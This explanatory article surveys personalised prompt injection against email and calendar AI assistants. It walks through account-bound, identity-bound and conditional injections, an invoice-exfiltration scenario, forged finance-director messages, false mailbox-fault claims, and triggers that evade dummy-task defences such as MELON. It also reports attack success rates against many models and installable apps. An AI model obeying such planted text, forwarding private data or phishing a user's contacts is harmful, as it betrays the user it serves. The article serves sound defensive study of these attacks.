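# Personalised prompt injection against AI assistants: attacks built on a user's accounts, contacts and identity

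## What personalised prompt injection is

Personalised prompt injection is an attack on an AI assistant through the material it reads for one particular person. An AI assistant here means a language model connected to a user's accounts, which can read the data in them and act through tools such as "send email". An attacker does not need the user's password to misuse the assistant, and may only need to write an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document and wait for the assistant to process it. The attack is personalised when it depends on facts about its target, such as which suppliers she deals with, who her manager is or what she did in her account last week.

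### How an assistant chooses its next action

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of requests that an email and calendar assistant has to handle. A user might ask for the current status of a project, and the assistant would search her recent emails and write a paragraph. She might ask it to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, and it would have to work out who they are, for instance from how often she has met them recently, and write to each of them. Or she might ask it to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, which it would first have to find elsewhere in her mailbox. In each case, the assistant needs information that isn't in the request. It gets that information from her mailbox, much of which other people wrote.

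*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three parts. The language model interprets the request and produces either a text answer or a call to a tool. The agent framework, a layer of ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input, defines the tools and carries out the calls. The email service stores, searches, sends and deletes the messages. The model can act on the mailbox only through the framework. It produces a call such as "search for messages from this supplier", and the framework carries out the call and adds the results to the model's input for the next step.

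That input is the context. Wu and colleagues write the context at step *t* as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

where P_sys is the developer's standing instructions, I_u the user's current request, M_t the mailbox content available to the model at that step, and Ω the set of tools. From all of this together the model selects either an email operation or a safe fallback, such as a refusal or a plain text reply. M_t may be empty at first. After a search it holds the bodies, headers and attachments of the retrieved messages, so the same request can lead to different actions depending on what the search brought in. An assistant has to work this way to be useful, because it could hardly answer an email whose contents had no influence on what it did.

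An AI assistant receives the user's words and a stranger's words in the same stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the text so far. SQL injection is a comparable flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, components that an outsider can induce to use privileges the outsider lacks. An email assistant has its user's privileges. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the user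 gains nothing by attacking an assistant that can do only what she could do herself, but a third party may gain a great deal.

### Indirect prompt injection and the terms around it

Indirect prompt injection is text that an outsider places in content the assistant reads, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues built a test assistant that could read and send email and look up contacts in an address book, and showed that one incoming message could make it forward the attack to the user's contacts.

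The words "did not ask for" matter in the definition because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the delegation, meaning what the user has authorised the assistant to do, explicitly or by evident intent. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is just part of the text to summarise. If she asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate command.

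An injection also doesn't have to contain a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. It matters whether the department head really did approve it, which no one can tell from the wording.

The payload is the part of a message that the attacker intends to influence the assistant. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) separates it from the carrier, the harmless-looking content that contains it, and from the delivery vector, the route by which it reaches the model. In a CV with hidden white text, for example, the CV is the carrier. McHugh uses "payload" only for the instruction, but a false statement such as the invented approval can have the same effect, so the word needs to cover both.

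A detector is a program that labels incoming text as an injection or as harmless, usually from the text alone. This is a handicap when the correct label depends on what the user has delegated to the assistant, because the text doesn't include that information.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Roughly 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

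Such figures mean little without the number of attempts. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against the newer Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within fifteen. Against Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases within fifteen attempts. An attacker can send fifteen messages to anyone with an email address, so the fifteen-attempt rate is probably more relevant when a patient attacker targets one person.

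### Delivery, content and activation

A personalised injection is an indirect prompt injection whose content or activation depends on facts about a particular user. An account-bound injection depends on the user's accounts: their contents, settings, history, permissions or connected services. An identity-bound injection depends on who the user is or whom she trusts: her name, role, contacts or relationships. Both terms are working labels, not established ones. Existing classifications have no category for these injections. None of the seven components in McHugh's model or the nine dimensions of Chang and colleagues covers whether an attacker fitted the text to one person. Chang and colleagues' conditionality dimension comes close, since a condition may concern the user's identity.

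An attacker can target a specific person in three ways. The first is through delivery, by sending the message to that person. Greshake and colleagues distinguished untargeted attacks on masses of people from attacks on specific individuals, and counted emailing someone an injection as an attack on a specific individual. By that standard, nearly every attack by email is targeted, even when the attacker knows nothing about the victim except their email address, as in the attack Wu and colleagues consider.

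If a message would work just as well in the inbox of a stranger at another company, it is personalised only in its delivery, which is a weak form of personalisation. The attacker may have chosen the victim carefully, perhaps because she handles money, but the text uses nothing about her and gives her assistant no more reason to comply than it would give anyone else's. The attacker can reuse the text unchanged, but this also helps defenders, because a filter can recognise a repeated message.

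The second place is the content of the payload, which uses facts about the user and would fail, or at least work less well, in a stranger's inbox. A false request that quotes a genuine invoice number is consistent with what the assistant finds when it searches the user's mailbox, but the number would match nothing in another mailbox. Obtaining these facts takes effort. Competitors in the study by Dziemian and colleagues knew the exact action they had to trigger and could read the whole preceding conversation before they wrote their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers would need separate reconnaissance for details such as the identifier of a particular email, and they treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

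Injected content can be personalised to different degrees. AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing assistants against injections, includes an attack template that *SIEVE* (2025) reproduces. The template is an urgent note written as if from the user and signed with her name. The name makes it identity-bound, but only slightly, because an attacker could reuse the template on another victim by changing only the name.

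The third place is activation, where the payload takes effect only for a certain person. In Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes sending one email to three recipients, himself included, with a different instruction for each name. All three opened it with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant whose context included the user's name, job title and manager. One received a greeting from a made-up persona, one a notice that access was denied, and one a summary in which Copilot had replaced the name of a university. The delivery and wording of the email were the same for all three. Such attacks are conditional injections, and the condition need not be a name.

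### The office manager and the supplier's invoice

For example, an office manager at a mid-sized firm has an assistant that can read and send email and edit her calendar. Every morning she asks it to summarise the new messages and list what needs her attention. This request authorises the assistant to read and report, but not to send anything.

One morning, the office manager's new mail includes a message about an invoice from a supplier. The assistant calls its search tool, and the framework adds the overnight messages, including this one, to the context alongside her request. An outsider wrote the message to get the assistant to email copies of the firm's recent invoices, with their prices and bank details, to an address outside the firm. The versions that follow all have this goal and differ only in how closely they fit the office manager.

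In the generic version, the message looks like any payment reminder. It contains a passage addressed to any AI system that may be processing the mail, with an instruction to forward recent invoices to the outside address. The attacker knows that offices receive invoices and that some use AI assistants, and could send the same text to ten thousand inboxes.

The account-bound version cites the number and amount of a real invoice in her mailbox and mentions the supplier meeting in her calendar for Thursday. It claims that the copies she sent last week arrived damaged and that the supplier needs them again before the meeting. The assistant can confirm the invoice and the meeting by searching, and may then also accept the invented claim about the damaged copies. The story would be unconvincing in a colleague's mailbox because the details wouldn't match.

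For the identity-bound version, the attacker needs to know more about the people involved than about their records. The message appears to come from the firm's finance director, who is the office manager's boss. It addresses the office manager by her first name, mentions that she is responsible for supplier accounts, and says that the two of them have agreed to let an outside auditor see the invoices. The message does not have to quote any document correctly, because it relies on their working relationship and an assistant is likely to give a director's word more weight than a stranger's.

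A real attacker could combine the two, or add a condition that keeps the payload inactive unless the office manager is reading it. How broadly she words her own request also matters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users against broad instructions, such as telling an assistant to review the email and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for malicious content to mislead the model. If she had given that instruction, forwarding some invoices to an auditor might have looked like part of the task.

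### How this differs from spear phishing

Personalised prompt injection resembles phishing, an older kind of fraud. NIST, the US standards institute, gives as one definition of phishing "tricking individuals into disclosing sensitive personal information through deceptive computer-based means". Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as tricking specific individuals into clicking links, sending credentials or otherwise giving access, and notes that it can be more effective than generic phishing but takes more time and money to prepare. Both kinds of phishing require the attacker to deceive a person, whereas prompt injection requires the attacker to deceive the assistant, and the person may never see the message.

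Each version of the invoice attack shows the difference. The generic version resembles a mass-mailed false invoice with a link to a fake login page, but the phishing email needs somebody to click the link, while the injection only needs the office manager to ask for her morning summary. In the account-bound version, a spear phisher would quote the invoice number to win her confidence, but she might still remember that she sent no copies last week. The assistant can check this only against its context and search results. When a message arrives from the finance director, the office manager may know that he is on a plane, or that he never uses her first name. The assistant can take such facts into account only if somebody has written them down where it can find them.

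An assistant that searches the user's inbox can also find personal details for the attacker, who then doesn't need to know them in advance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up on restructuring materials and claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails, including anything about a new employee process. The email did not contain the employee's name and address, which the assistant had to find in the inbox. Because a largely generic message could extract very personal data, the sensitivity of the stolen data is a poor guide to whether an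 attack was personalised.

One fraud can also follow the other. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list several goals an attacker might have, including getting the assistant to write to one of the user's coworkers and ask them to approve a security-sensitive action. The coworker would then face something close to spear phishing, except that the email really would come from the office manager's account.

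## How an injection is fitted to one person

An attacker can fit an injection to one person by researching the target beforehand and writing the details into the message. This takes effort for each victim and produces a text that suits nobody else. The attacker can also refer to details without knowing them, for instance by mentioning "the user's manager", and let the assistant fill them in from the user's own data when it reads the message. The attacker can then send everyone the same text with almost no extra effort per victim, but has to guess which details the assistant will be able to find.

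### What the attacker needs to know

The least demanding attack requires only the user's email address, which is all that Wu and colleagues assume the attacker has. A work address often also reveals the user's name and employer, which is enough for the attacker to sign a note with her name.

An attacker can also guess fairly easily what a user will ask her assistant to do, because many people make the same few requests. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested whether mentioning the request helps an attacker. They gave web agents, running on six different models, ordinary tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and planted text that urged the agent to click a link or button. The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, about 25%. In a separate experiment, the planted text mentioned the task. For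 example, a link in a calendar entry offered "the event details" instead of "the content". This light tailoring multiplied the success rate by up to nearly six. It used no facts about the user, since the same wording would suit anyone who asked about that event, but it is direct evidence that an injection can work better when it fits what the assistant is doing.

An attacker can learn a person's role, colleagues, interests or travel plans from public posts and company web pages. Invoice numbers and the wording of earlier emails are rarely public, but an attacker can get them from their own correspondence with the user or by breaking into the account of someone who has corresponded with the user. In the office manager's case, whoever controls the supplier's mailbox can find the invoice number, the amount and the time of Thursday's meeting there, without breaking into her account.

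The most demanding attack requires read access to the user's private conversations with her assistant, which *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker has. An attacker with that access has already breached the user's privacy and needs the injection only to make the assistant act.

A fact that is hard to get is not always more useful to an attacker, because the assistant may be unable to confirm it. An assistant connected to a mailbox can confirm an invoice number but probably not the user's taste in music, so a detail from a supplier's mailbox is likely to persuade it more than one from a holiday photo.

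### The cost of personalising from public posts

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) studied how easily an attacker can turn public posts into personal messages. They drew 200 profiles at random from 10,000 public Instagram accounts and collected up to 20 recent posts from each, for a total of 3,268. Five language models then extracted details about each person and wrote phishing emails. Each email combined one of seven forms of manipulation, such as impersonation or a tempting offer, with some personal context: a location, a relationship, an interest, a mood or an event. The models could decline when a profile contained too little information. They produced 17,916 emails, and the researchers sent none of them to the people profiled.

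Most of the useful information came from the first few posts. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured it by the entropy of the text (roughly, how varied it is), divided by the maximum possible entropy to compare long and short posts. Each post after the fifth raised this measure by less than 0.03, and by the tenth post the gain was below 0.01. Posts continued to add new names of people, places and organisations, at 0.4 to 0.8 per post, but few new kinds of detail. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts.

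They estimate that each email costs $0.002 to $0.004 to write, which looks too low for GPT-4, the most expensive model in the study. GPT-4 used an average of about 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens per email, which comes to roughly $0.012 at the prices they quote for the related GPT-4o ($10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens). Neither figure seems to include collecting the posts. Even at the higher price, a thousand personalised emails would cost about $12 to write, so the writing is no longer an obstacle.

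Three models judged each email's quality on eight yes-or-no criteria, and none judged emails it had written. Their majority verdicts agreed with human annotators on 97.75% of the labels in a sample of 150 emails. Between 75% and 92% of the generated emails counted as personalised, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 8.6% of 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an industry database. The low figure suggests that many of the real emails were only loosely targeted, which makes them a weak baseline.

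The researchers also recruited 70 people to rate emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. One group saw generated phishing emails and the other saw real phishing emails, both mixed with harmless office correspondence. The generated emails averaged 2.75, lower than the 3.11 that the same group gave the harmless emails. The real phishing emails averaged 4.44. However, the participants were strangers to the targets and judged screenshots without knowing whether any of the details were true. Their ratings show how plausible such messages look to an outsider, but not how often a real target would act on one.

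No assistant read any of these emails, so the study shows that personalisation now takes little effort but not whether it makes an injection more effective. The emails' invented details are also a reason for caution in applying the study's other results to assistants. An email usually included only one or two real details about the target, and most of the 17 to 50 names, places and other entities it mentioned were invented. A human reader may accept an invented club or event because it appears beside a correct detail, but an assistant that searched the user's mailbox would find no trace of it. Whether this would stop the attack depends on whether the assistant searches and how it interprets an empty result.

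### Facts that the assistant supplies

Rehberger's Copilot demonstration, published by Embrace The Red in early March 2024, shows how an attacker can personalise an injection without research. A sender called "AI Tester" emailed three recipients a biography of Albert Einstein that contained visible instructions for each of them. On a video call, each recipient asked Copilot, in Edge or Teams, to analyse their copy. The results were a greeting, an access denial and a summary of Einstein's life that named the University of Washington in Zurich instead of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology.

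Copilot used the name in its context to choose which instructions to follow. Embrace The Red compares this to "whoami", a command that intruders run on a computer to find out whose account they have reached. The demonstration involved three people and one email, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the method was. Its only harmful effect was false or missing text in a chat window. But it showed that an assistant could match an attack to its reader using only the information the developer had provided to make the assistant helpful.

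Rehberger reported the behaviour to Microsoft, which replied that it did not need an immediate fix. Microsoft (2025) later said that it generally counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking data or taking an action the user did not intend. A strange greeting would probably not meet that standard, but an attacker could use the same mechanism to select the victim of a more serious attack.

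Microsoft has since strengthened Copilot's defences. According to its documentation, classifiers now look for injections at several layers, and the company has blocked some known ways of sending data out, including one that Rehberger reported. Conditional attacks kept working in other forms for some time. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes documents whose instructions took effect only after the user's next reply. Rehberger reported these in late 2025, and Microsoft fixed the problems between December 2025 and March 2026. When Rehberger retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, it consistently blocked the document, most likely because of new guardrails and input filters. Rehberger maintains that injection has no deterministic fix and that developers should limit what an assistant can do. None of these accounts mentions a retest of the 2024 email, so it is unclear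 whether it would still work.

Copilot also has more information about its users than it did in 2024. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) reports that its work profile held the user's job title and location, taken from the company directory. Microsoft's support page also lists chats, work data and usage signals as information Copilot can use for personal recommendations. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, this personalisation is on by default and includes details inferred from past chats. An attacker can write an instruction that refers to any of these facts, and the instruction may work if the fact is in the context when Copilot reads the message.

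An injection can also name a type of data and leave the assistant to find the value. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fictitious banking assistant. The injected text asked for items such as the user's account balance and address, and the assistant had to supply whatever it had seen while working on the user's real request. The attacker knew the user's name and the name of the model, but not the balance or address. The attack succeeded in around 20% of cases for most of the six models, though the result depended heavily on the items requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases when the items did not include a password, but a request for the password alone failed on every model except Llama 4. The models are now old, so these rates are dated.

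*The AI Is the Phisher*, a 2026 account by two researchers at the security company Radware, describes how an assistant can also write the phishing content. The attacker plants instructions in a shared document or an email and waits for a request that makes the assistant read it. In one demonstration, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant generated a file that looked like an Amazon checkout page and offered it as the answer. It had fields for her password, address and card details, and sent whatever she entered to the attacker. The attacker had chosen the fields in advance but not the shop. If she had asked for help with a banking task, the assistant could have produced a page to match that instead.

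A second Radware demonstration used data that the assistant already had. When the user asked for help with a finance report, the assistant also collected personal information from its memory and connected services and put it in a file that sent the information out when she opened it. This included her home address, phone number, workplace and the time she usually visited a café. Without the assistant, an attacker would have had to observe her for a long time to learn these things.

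Radware demonstrated this class of attack on both Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and reported it to both companies in January 2026. Microsoft passed the findings to its product team. OpenAI's bug-bounty programme classified the report as "Not Applicable", saying it did not show how the attack differed from persuading a victim to open any malicious file. The objection has some force, since the user has to open a file in both demonstrations. Radware replied that the user is more likely to open the file because she asked for the answer and received it from a system she trusted. That seems right, but Radware gives no success rates and did not test user behaviour. In later tests, neither attack worked on either assistant.

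The outsider may never see the personal facts. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines agents that make suggestions unprompted, and content providers who plant text to make those agents promote a chosen item. The agent looks for a true connection between the user's circumstances and the item, and recommends the item on that basis. Text planted for a hotel, for example, might lead the agent to mention that the hotel is close to the user's Thursday meeting. The agent does the matching, so the provider does not need to know about the meeting beforehand and does not learn of it from the recommendation.

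### Conditional injections

A conditional injection is an instruction that the assistant is meant to follow only if a condition holds. Chang and colleagues allow the condition to concern the user's identity or request, or the state of the system. It may hold immediately or only in a later interaction.

The simplest trigger is a name, as in Rehberger's email. An attacker who does not know the right name can use a role instead. An instruction for whoever approves payments would apply to the office manager if the assistant has her job title. A trigger can also depend on the request. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, but only if the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. Nothing happens if she asks for a summary, but the instruction still takes effect if she asks for the payment later in the same session.

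Other triggers depend on later events. In Rehberger's attack on Copilot's memory, the instruction took effect when the user gave any answer to a harmless question about whether the summary had been helpful. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests longer delays, in which a payload stored in the assistant's memory stays inactive until the user brings up money, health, law, tax or identity in another session.

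A conditional injection has a personal trigger when the trigger depends on something true of few users, such as a name, a position or a particular customer. Almost anyone might ask for a payment or mention their taxes, so these triggers determine when an injection takes effect more than whom it affects. Chang and colleagues describe a real attack on a command-line assistant in which instructions in a spreadsheet cell took effect when the user asked about a customer called Johann. This was formally a request trigger, but it would be useless against somebody with no such customer.

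Conditions can make an injection harder to notice. An emailed injection can reach many inboxes but act in only one, so a colleague or security analyst who opens the email with an assistant may get an ordinary summary. The attacker can also have the injection wait for a request that makes its action look natural. Sending an invoice somewhere is less conspicuous when the user has just asked to pay it.

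The method also has a weakness, because the model rather than a program evaluates the trigger. The model reads the condition along with everything else and may misjudge it or lack the fact it needs. An instruction for "the finance director" is of little use to the attacker if the assistant has no record of anybody's job. Each condition the attacker adds to select the victim is another way for the attack to fail.

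### Why a test can leave the trigger unmet

Some defences look for injections by running the assistant on a dummy task. MELON, one of the defences that Chang and colleagues tested, compares how the assistant behaves with the user's real request and with a masked one. If the assistant tries to send an email in both runs, the instruction must have come from the outside text rather than the user's request. Another method gives the model a task with a known answer alongside the suspicious text, and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model has followed instructions in that text.

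Both methods assume that an injection will act whatever the task is. Suppose the supplier's message contains the conditional instruction about paying the invoice, and the office manager asks her assistant to pay. In the real run, her request triggers the instruction, and the assistant pays the invoice and sends a copy to the attacker. In the comparison run, the defence replaces her request with a dummy task that doesn't involve a payment, so the assistant sends nothing. Because the two runs differ, as they would with a harmless message, the defence does not intervene.

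A trigger based on the user's identity probably would not activate in a test that uses an invented user or someone else's profile. It could still activate in a comparison run inside the user's own account, because a dummy task hides her request but not necessarily her name or job title.

Random sampling does not solve this problem unless the sample is very large. Suppose that a trigger holds for 1 user in 500, and that a firm checks a suspicious message by running an assistant with 20 randomly chosen user profiles. Each profile has a 499/500 chance of leaving the trigger unmet. If the choices are independent, the chance that at least one profile meets it is

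P = 1 − (499/500)^20 ≈ 0.039

With 20 profiles, the firm has about a 3.9% chance of seeing the injection take effect. It would need 347 profiles for an even chance and 1,497 for a 95% chance. If it has exactly 500 users and never picks the same one twice, 20 profiles give a 4% chance, and only a test of all 500 is certain to include the right person. These figures also assume that the assistant always follows the injection once its trigger condition is met. If it does so half the time, the chance with 20 independent profiles falls to about 2%.

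The attacker does not face these odds, because a message sent to all 500 users is certain to reach its target. The firm could do much better by testing each message with the recipient's profile, which would always set off a trigger based on their name or role. But the test would then need access to their personal data, and the firm still would not know what they were going to ask next.

### Conditionality in the nine-dimension taxonomy

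Chang and colleagues classify each injection together with the user's task and the system that processes it. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions with two categories each:

- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attacker has split the attack across several inputs
- whether the user can see the instruction
- whether a person could understand it without decoding
- whether it is conditional
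- whether it is meant to change what the assistant stores for later
- whether it concerns the subject of the user's task
- whether it changes the assistant's choice of actions or only their content
- whether it leaves the user's task intact

A property was included only if no other dimension could express it and it made a material difference to defences. Conditionality makes such a difference because a dummy-task test may detect an unconditional injection but miss a conditional version of it.

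Chang and colleagues then applied the taxonomy to nine benchmarks. Most contained mainly unconditional attacks, and conditional ones appeared chiefly in benchmarks designed to study them, such as Trojan Hippo. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its variety. LLMail-Inject, collected from a public contest, has 208,095 unique attacks but only four scenarios. Across all nine benchmarks, 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories (13.2%) never occurred in the same attack. Among the rarer properties, which include conditionality, hidden text and changes to memory, 15 of 36 pairs were missing.

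Some of these gaps are easy to fill. A researcher can encode an existing attack so that a person can't read it, and leave the rest of the test unchanged. But adding a trigger condition usually means changing the test too, because something in it has to meet the condition. If the trigger is a job title, the simulated user needs a job.

The survey probably overstates the coverage of personalised attacks. The taxonomy puts all conditions in one category, whether they depend on the user's name or on a topic that anybody might raise. The triggers in Trojan Hippo, for example, are topics. A benchmark could therefore contain many conditional attacks but none that depend on who the user is.

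Chang and colleagues also took 40 cases from the office-assistant part of AgentDojo and had a model rewrite the attack in each one. The rewritten attacks were conditional, stayed on the subject of the user's task, and changed only the content of the assistant's actions. Against an assistant running on GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones did. Three succeeded when a text classifier was added. Only one succeeded with CaMeL, a system that separates planning from untrusted data, but the assistant then completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

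With MELON, 8 of the rewritten attacks succeeded, one more than with no defence. This would be expected if the masked task did not meet the attacks' trigger conditions. But the rewriting changed three properties at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from those conditions, and a difference of one case in 40 could easily be chance.

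## False claims about the user's own account and activity

If an office manager asks her assistant for a summary and an order hidden in an email tells it to forward invoices, the two requests conflict, and developers train models to put the user's request first. An attacker can avoid this conflict by giving the assistant false information instead of an order. For example, the attacker might write that a mailbox fault is holding up the summary and that the usual fix is to copy some messages to another address. An assistant that believes this may forward the invoices in order to produce the summary.

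### How a false premise changes the assistant's choice

Wu and colleagues add a step to their model of the assistant to describe this. From the context C_t, the model forms a view of the condition of the mailbox,

E_t = Φ(C_t)

and then chooses its action in the light of that view:

a_t = π(P_sys, I_u, M_t, E_t, Ω)

The model infers E_t from whatever text is in the context, including messages from strangers, rather than getting it from the email service. A stranger's description of a delivery failure can therefore lead it to the same conclusion as a real failure. The developer's instructions P_sys and the user's request I_u stay the same, but the model then applies them to a situation that doesn't exist. A rule against unnecessary deletion offers little protection once the model infers that deletion is necessary.

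Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, draw a similar line between injected instructions and injected data. They divide the data in the context into trusted data D_T, which the assistant's own tools generate (the sender field of an email, for example), and untrusted data D_U, such as the body of the email. An ordinary injection works when the model treats the attacker's text D_A as part of its instructions I. A data injection works when the model treats that text as part of the trusted data:

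LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Choi and colleagues imitated the formatting of tool output, so that the assistant treated the attacker's text almost as if its own tools had reported it. The assistant still worked on the user's task, but with the attacker's data. Against agents with state-of-the-art defences, this attack succeeded in up to 50.0% of cases, while injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7%.

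There is also evidence that an attack does better when its result resembles what the user wanted. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a public announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attacker could try to make the assistant print an unrelated word, or write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The researchers tested seven models and allowed three attempts per case. On language tasks, attacks that aimed for a nearly correct answer with an error in it succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated aim, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For nearly correct answers with something harmful added, the gain was 1.7 to 17.3 points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, the unrelated attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases and those that introduced an error in 36.7%.

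The smaller gain for harmful results suggests that tying an attack to the task helps less when the outcome is plainly bad. The model that wrote these attacks had the user's request, the source documents and a correct answer, which is more than most outsiders would have.

### An attack built on invented mailbox faults

Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows much less, only the victim's email address. The attacker cannot access her device, her password, the mail server or the assistant's instructions. The possible damage depends on the assistant's permissions, since an assistant that can only read and summarise cannot send anything out.

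Each message in their attack makes a false technical claim about the mailbox, for instance that storage has run out or that a delivery has failed. It also presents the action the attacker wants as the standard administrative remedy for the supposed fault. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the messages using reference material on email systems.

The researchers built test assistants from four agent frameworks and six models. They tested four attack goals: sending private emails to the attacker, sending phishing emails to the user's contacts, showing the user false information, and filling the mailbox with drafts or deleting messages. For every combination of goal and model, they generated five messages and tried each on all four frameworks, for 480 trials in total. A trial counted as a success only if the intended effect occurred, such as the private email arriving in the attacker's inbox.

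They ran the same number of trials with each of nine other attacks. Four were fixed templates that simply order the assistant to do something. Two were messages that a language model wrote, one in the style of an email administrator. The other three, GCG, PAIR and TAP, are automated methods that repeatedly revise a text until it works on a practice model.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates (four kinds) | 4.58% to 8.13% |
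| Written freely by a language model | 14.38% |
| Written in the style of an email administrator | 22.50% |
| GCG | 5.00% |
| PAIR | 26.04% |
| TAP | 33.13% |
| False mailbox fault with a supporting argument | 73.54% |

The false-fault attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials. It succeeded least often when the goal was to send phishing emails (67.50%) and most often when the goal was only to mislead the user (79.17%). Its success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.50%) and highest against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85.00%). None of the six models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so current assistants may resist the attack better.

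The comparison with the automated methods probably exaggerates the advantage of false fault notices. Wu and colleagues tuned the automated attacks on versions of Vicuna, an older open model, and sent the texts unchanged to much newer models. Vicuna also wrote the TAP messages, while the far more capable DeepSeek-R1 wrote the false fault notices. An attacker who tuned the automated attacks on a current model might well exceed 33.13%. The administrator-style messages are a fairer comparison because they came from the same kind of generator and had a similar tone. They succeeded less than a third as often as the fault notices.

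The 480 trials are also not fully independent, because they used only 120 different messages. The published 95% interval of 69.42% to 77.29% does not account for this, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, though hardly enough to explain a gap of 51 points.

### What the false claim contributes

Wu and colleagues removed each part of the message in turn to find out which mattered. Without the invented fault, the success rate fell to 23.13%, almost the same as for the administrator-style messages. Technical language and a procedural argument therefore achieve little when the message doesn't claim that something is wrong. With the invented fault but without the argument, the rate was 40.42%, so some models apparently inferred why the fault called for the attacker's action.

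The false claim of a fault mattered most for actions that change the mailbox. Removing it reduced the average success rate from 70.83% to about 16% when the goal was to create drafts or delete messages, and from 79.17% to about 34% when the goal was to mislead the user. This is perhaps because it takes less justification to get an assistant to display text than to delete an email.

Two annotators also read the models' available reasoning in all 353 successful attacks. In every case, they found that the model had taken the fault to be real, concluded that it was blocking the user's task, and decided to fix it before continuing. This fits the proposed explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the removal experiments, because the annotators read only successful attacks for this purpose and a model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its action.

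In 48 of the 127 failed attacks, the assistant did not accept the story. It doubted or ignored the supposed fault in 27 of these and rejected the proposed remedy in 21. In another 28 it refused outright or asked for confirmation. It carried out the action incompletely or incorrectly in 25, and a missing tool, missing permission or software error stopped it in 12. In the last 14, the assistant's actions did not meet the researchers' definition of success. Although the supposed fault was false in all 480 trials, the assistants doubted or ignored it in only 27 (5.6%).

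### Tests on 63 applications

Wu and colleagues then tested email assistants that people can install. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, and kept the 63 that they could get working with a test mailbox. Many were well known, with 41 having at least 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Of the 63 assistants, 57 could act without asking the user to confirm each step. The tests used invented private data and mailboxes that the researchers controlled, and their only goal was to extract a private email.

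One set of tests covered all 63 applications on Gmail with each of the six models, for 378 combinations. Another covered the compatible applications on ten email services with one model, GPT-5.2, for 492 combinations. The attack eventually succeeded in all 870, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the Gmail tests and 1.89 across the ten services. The total appears to include the 63 combinations of Gmail and GPT-5.2 twice, which would leave 807 distinct combinations.

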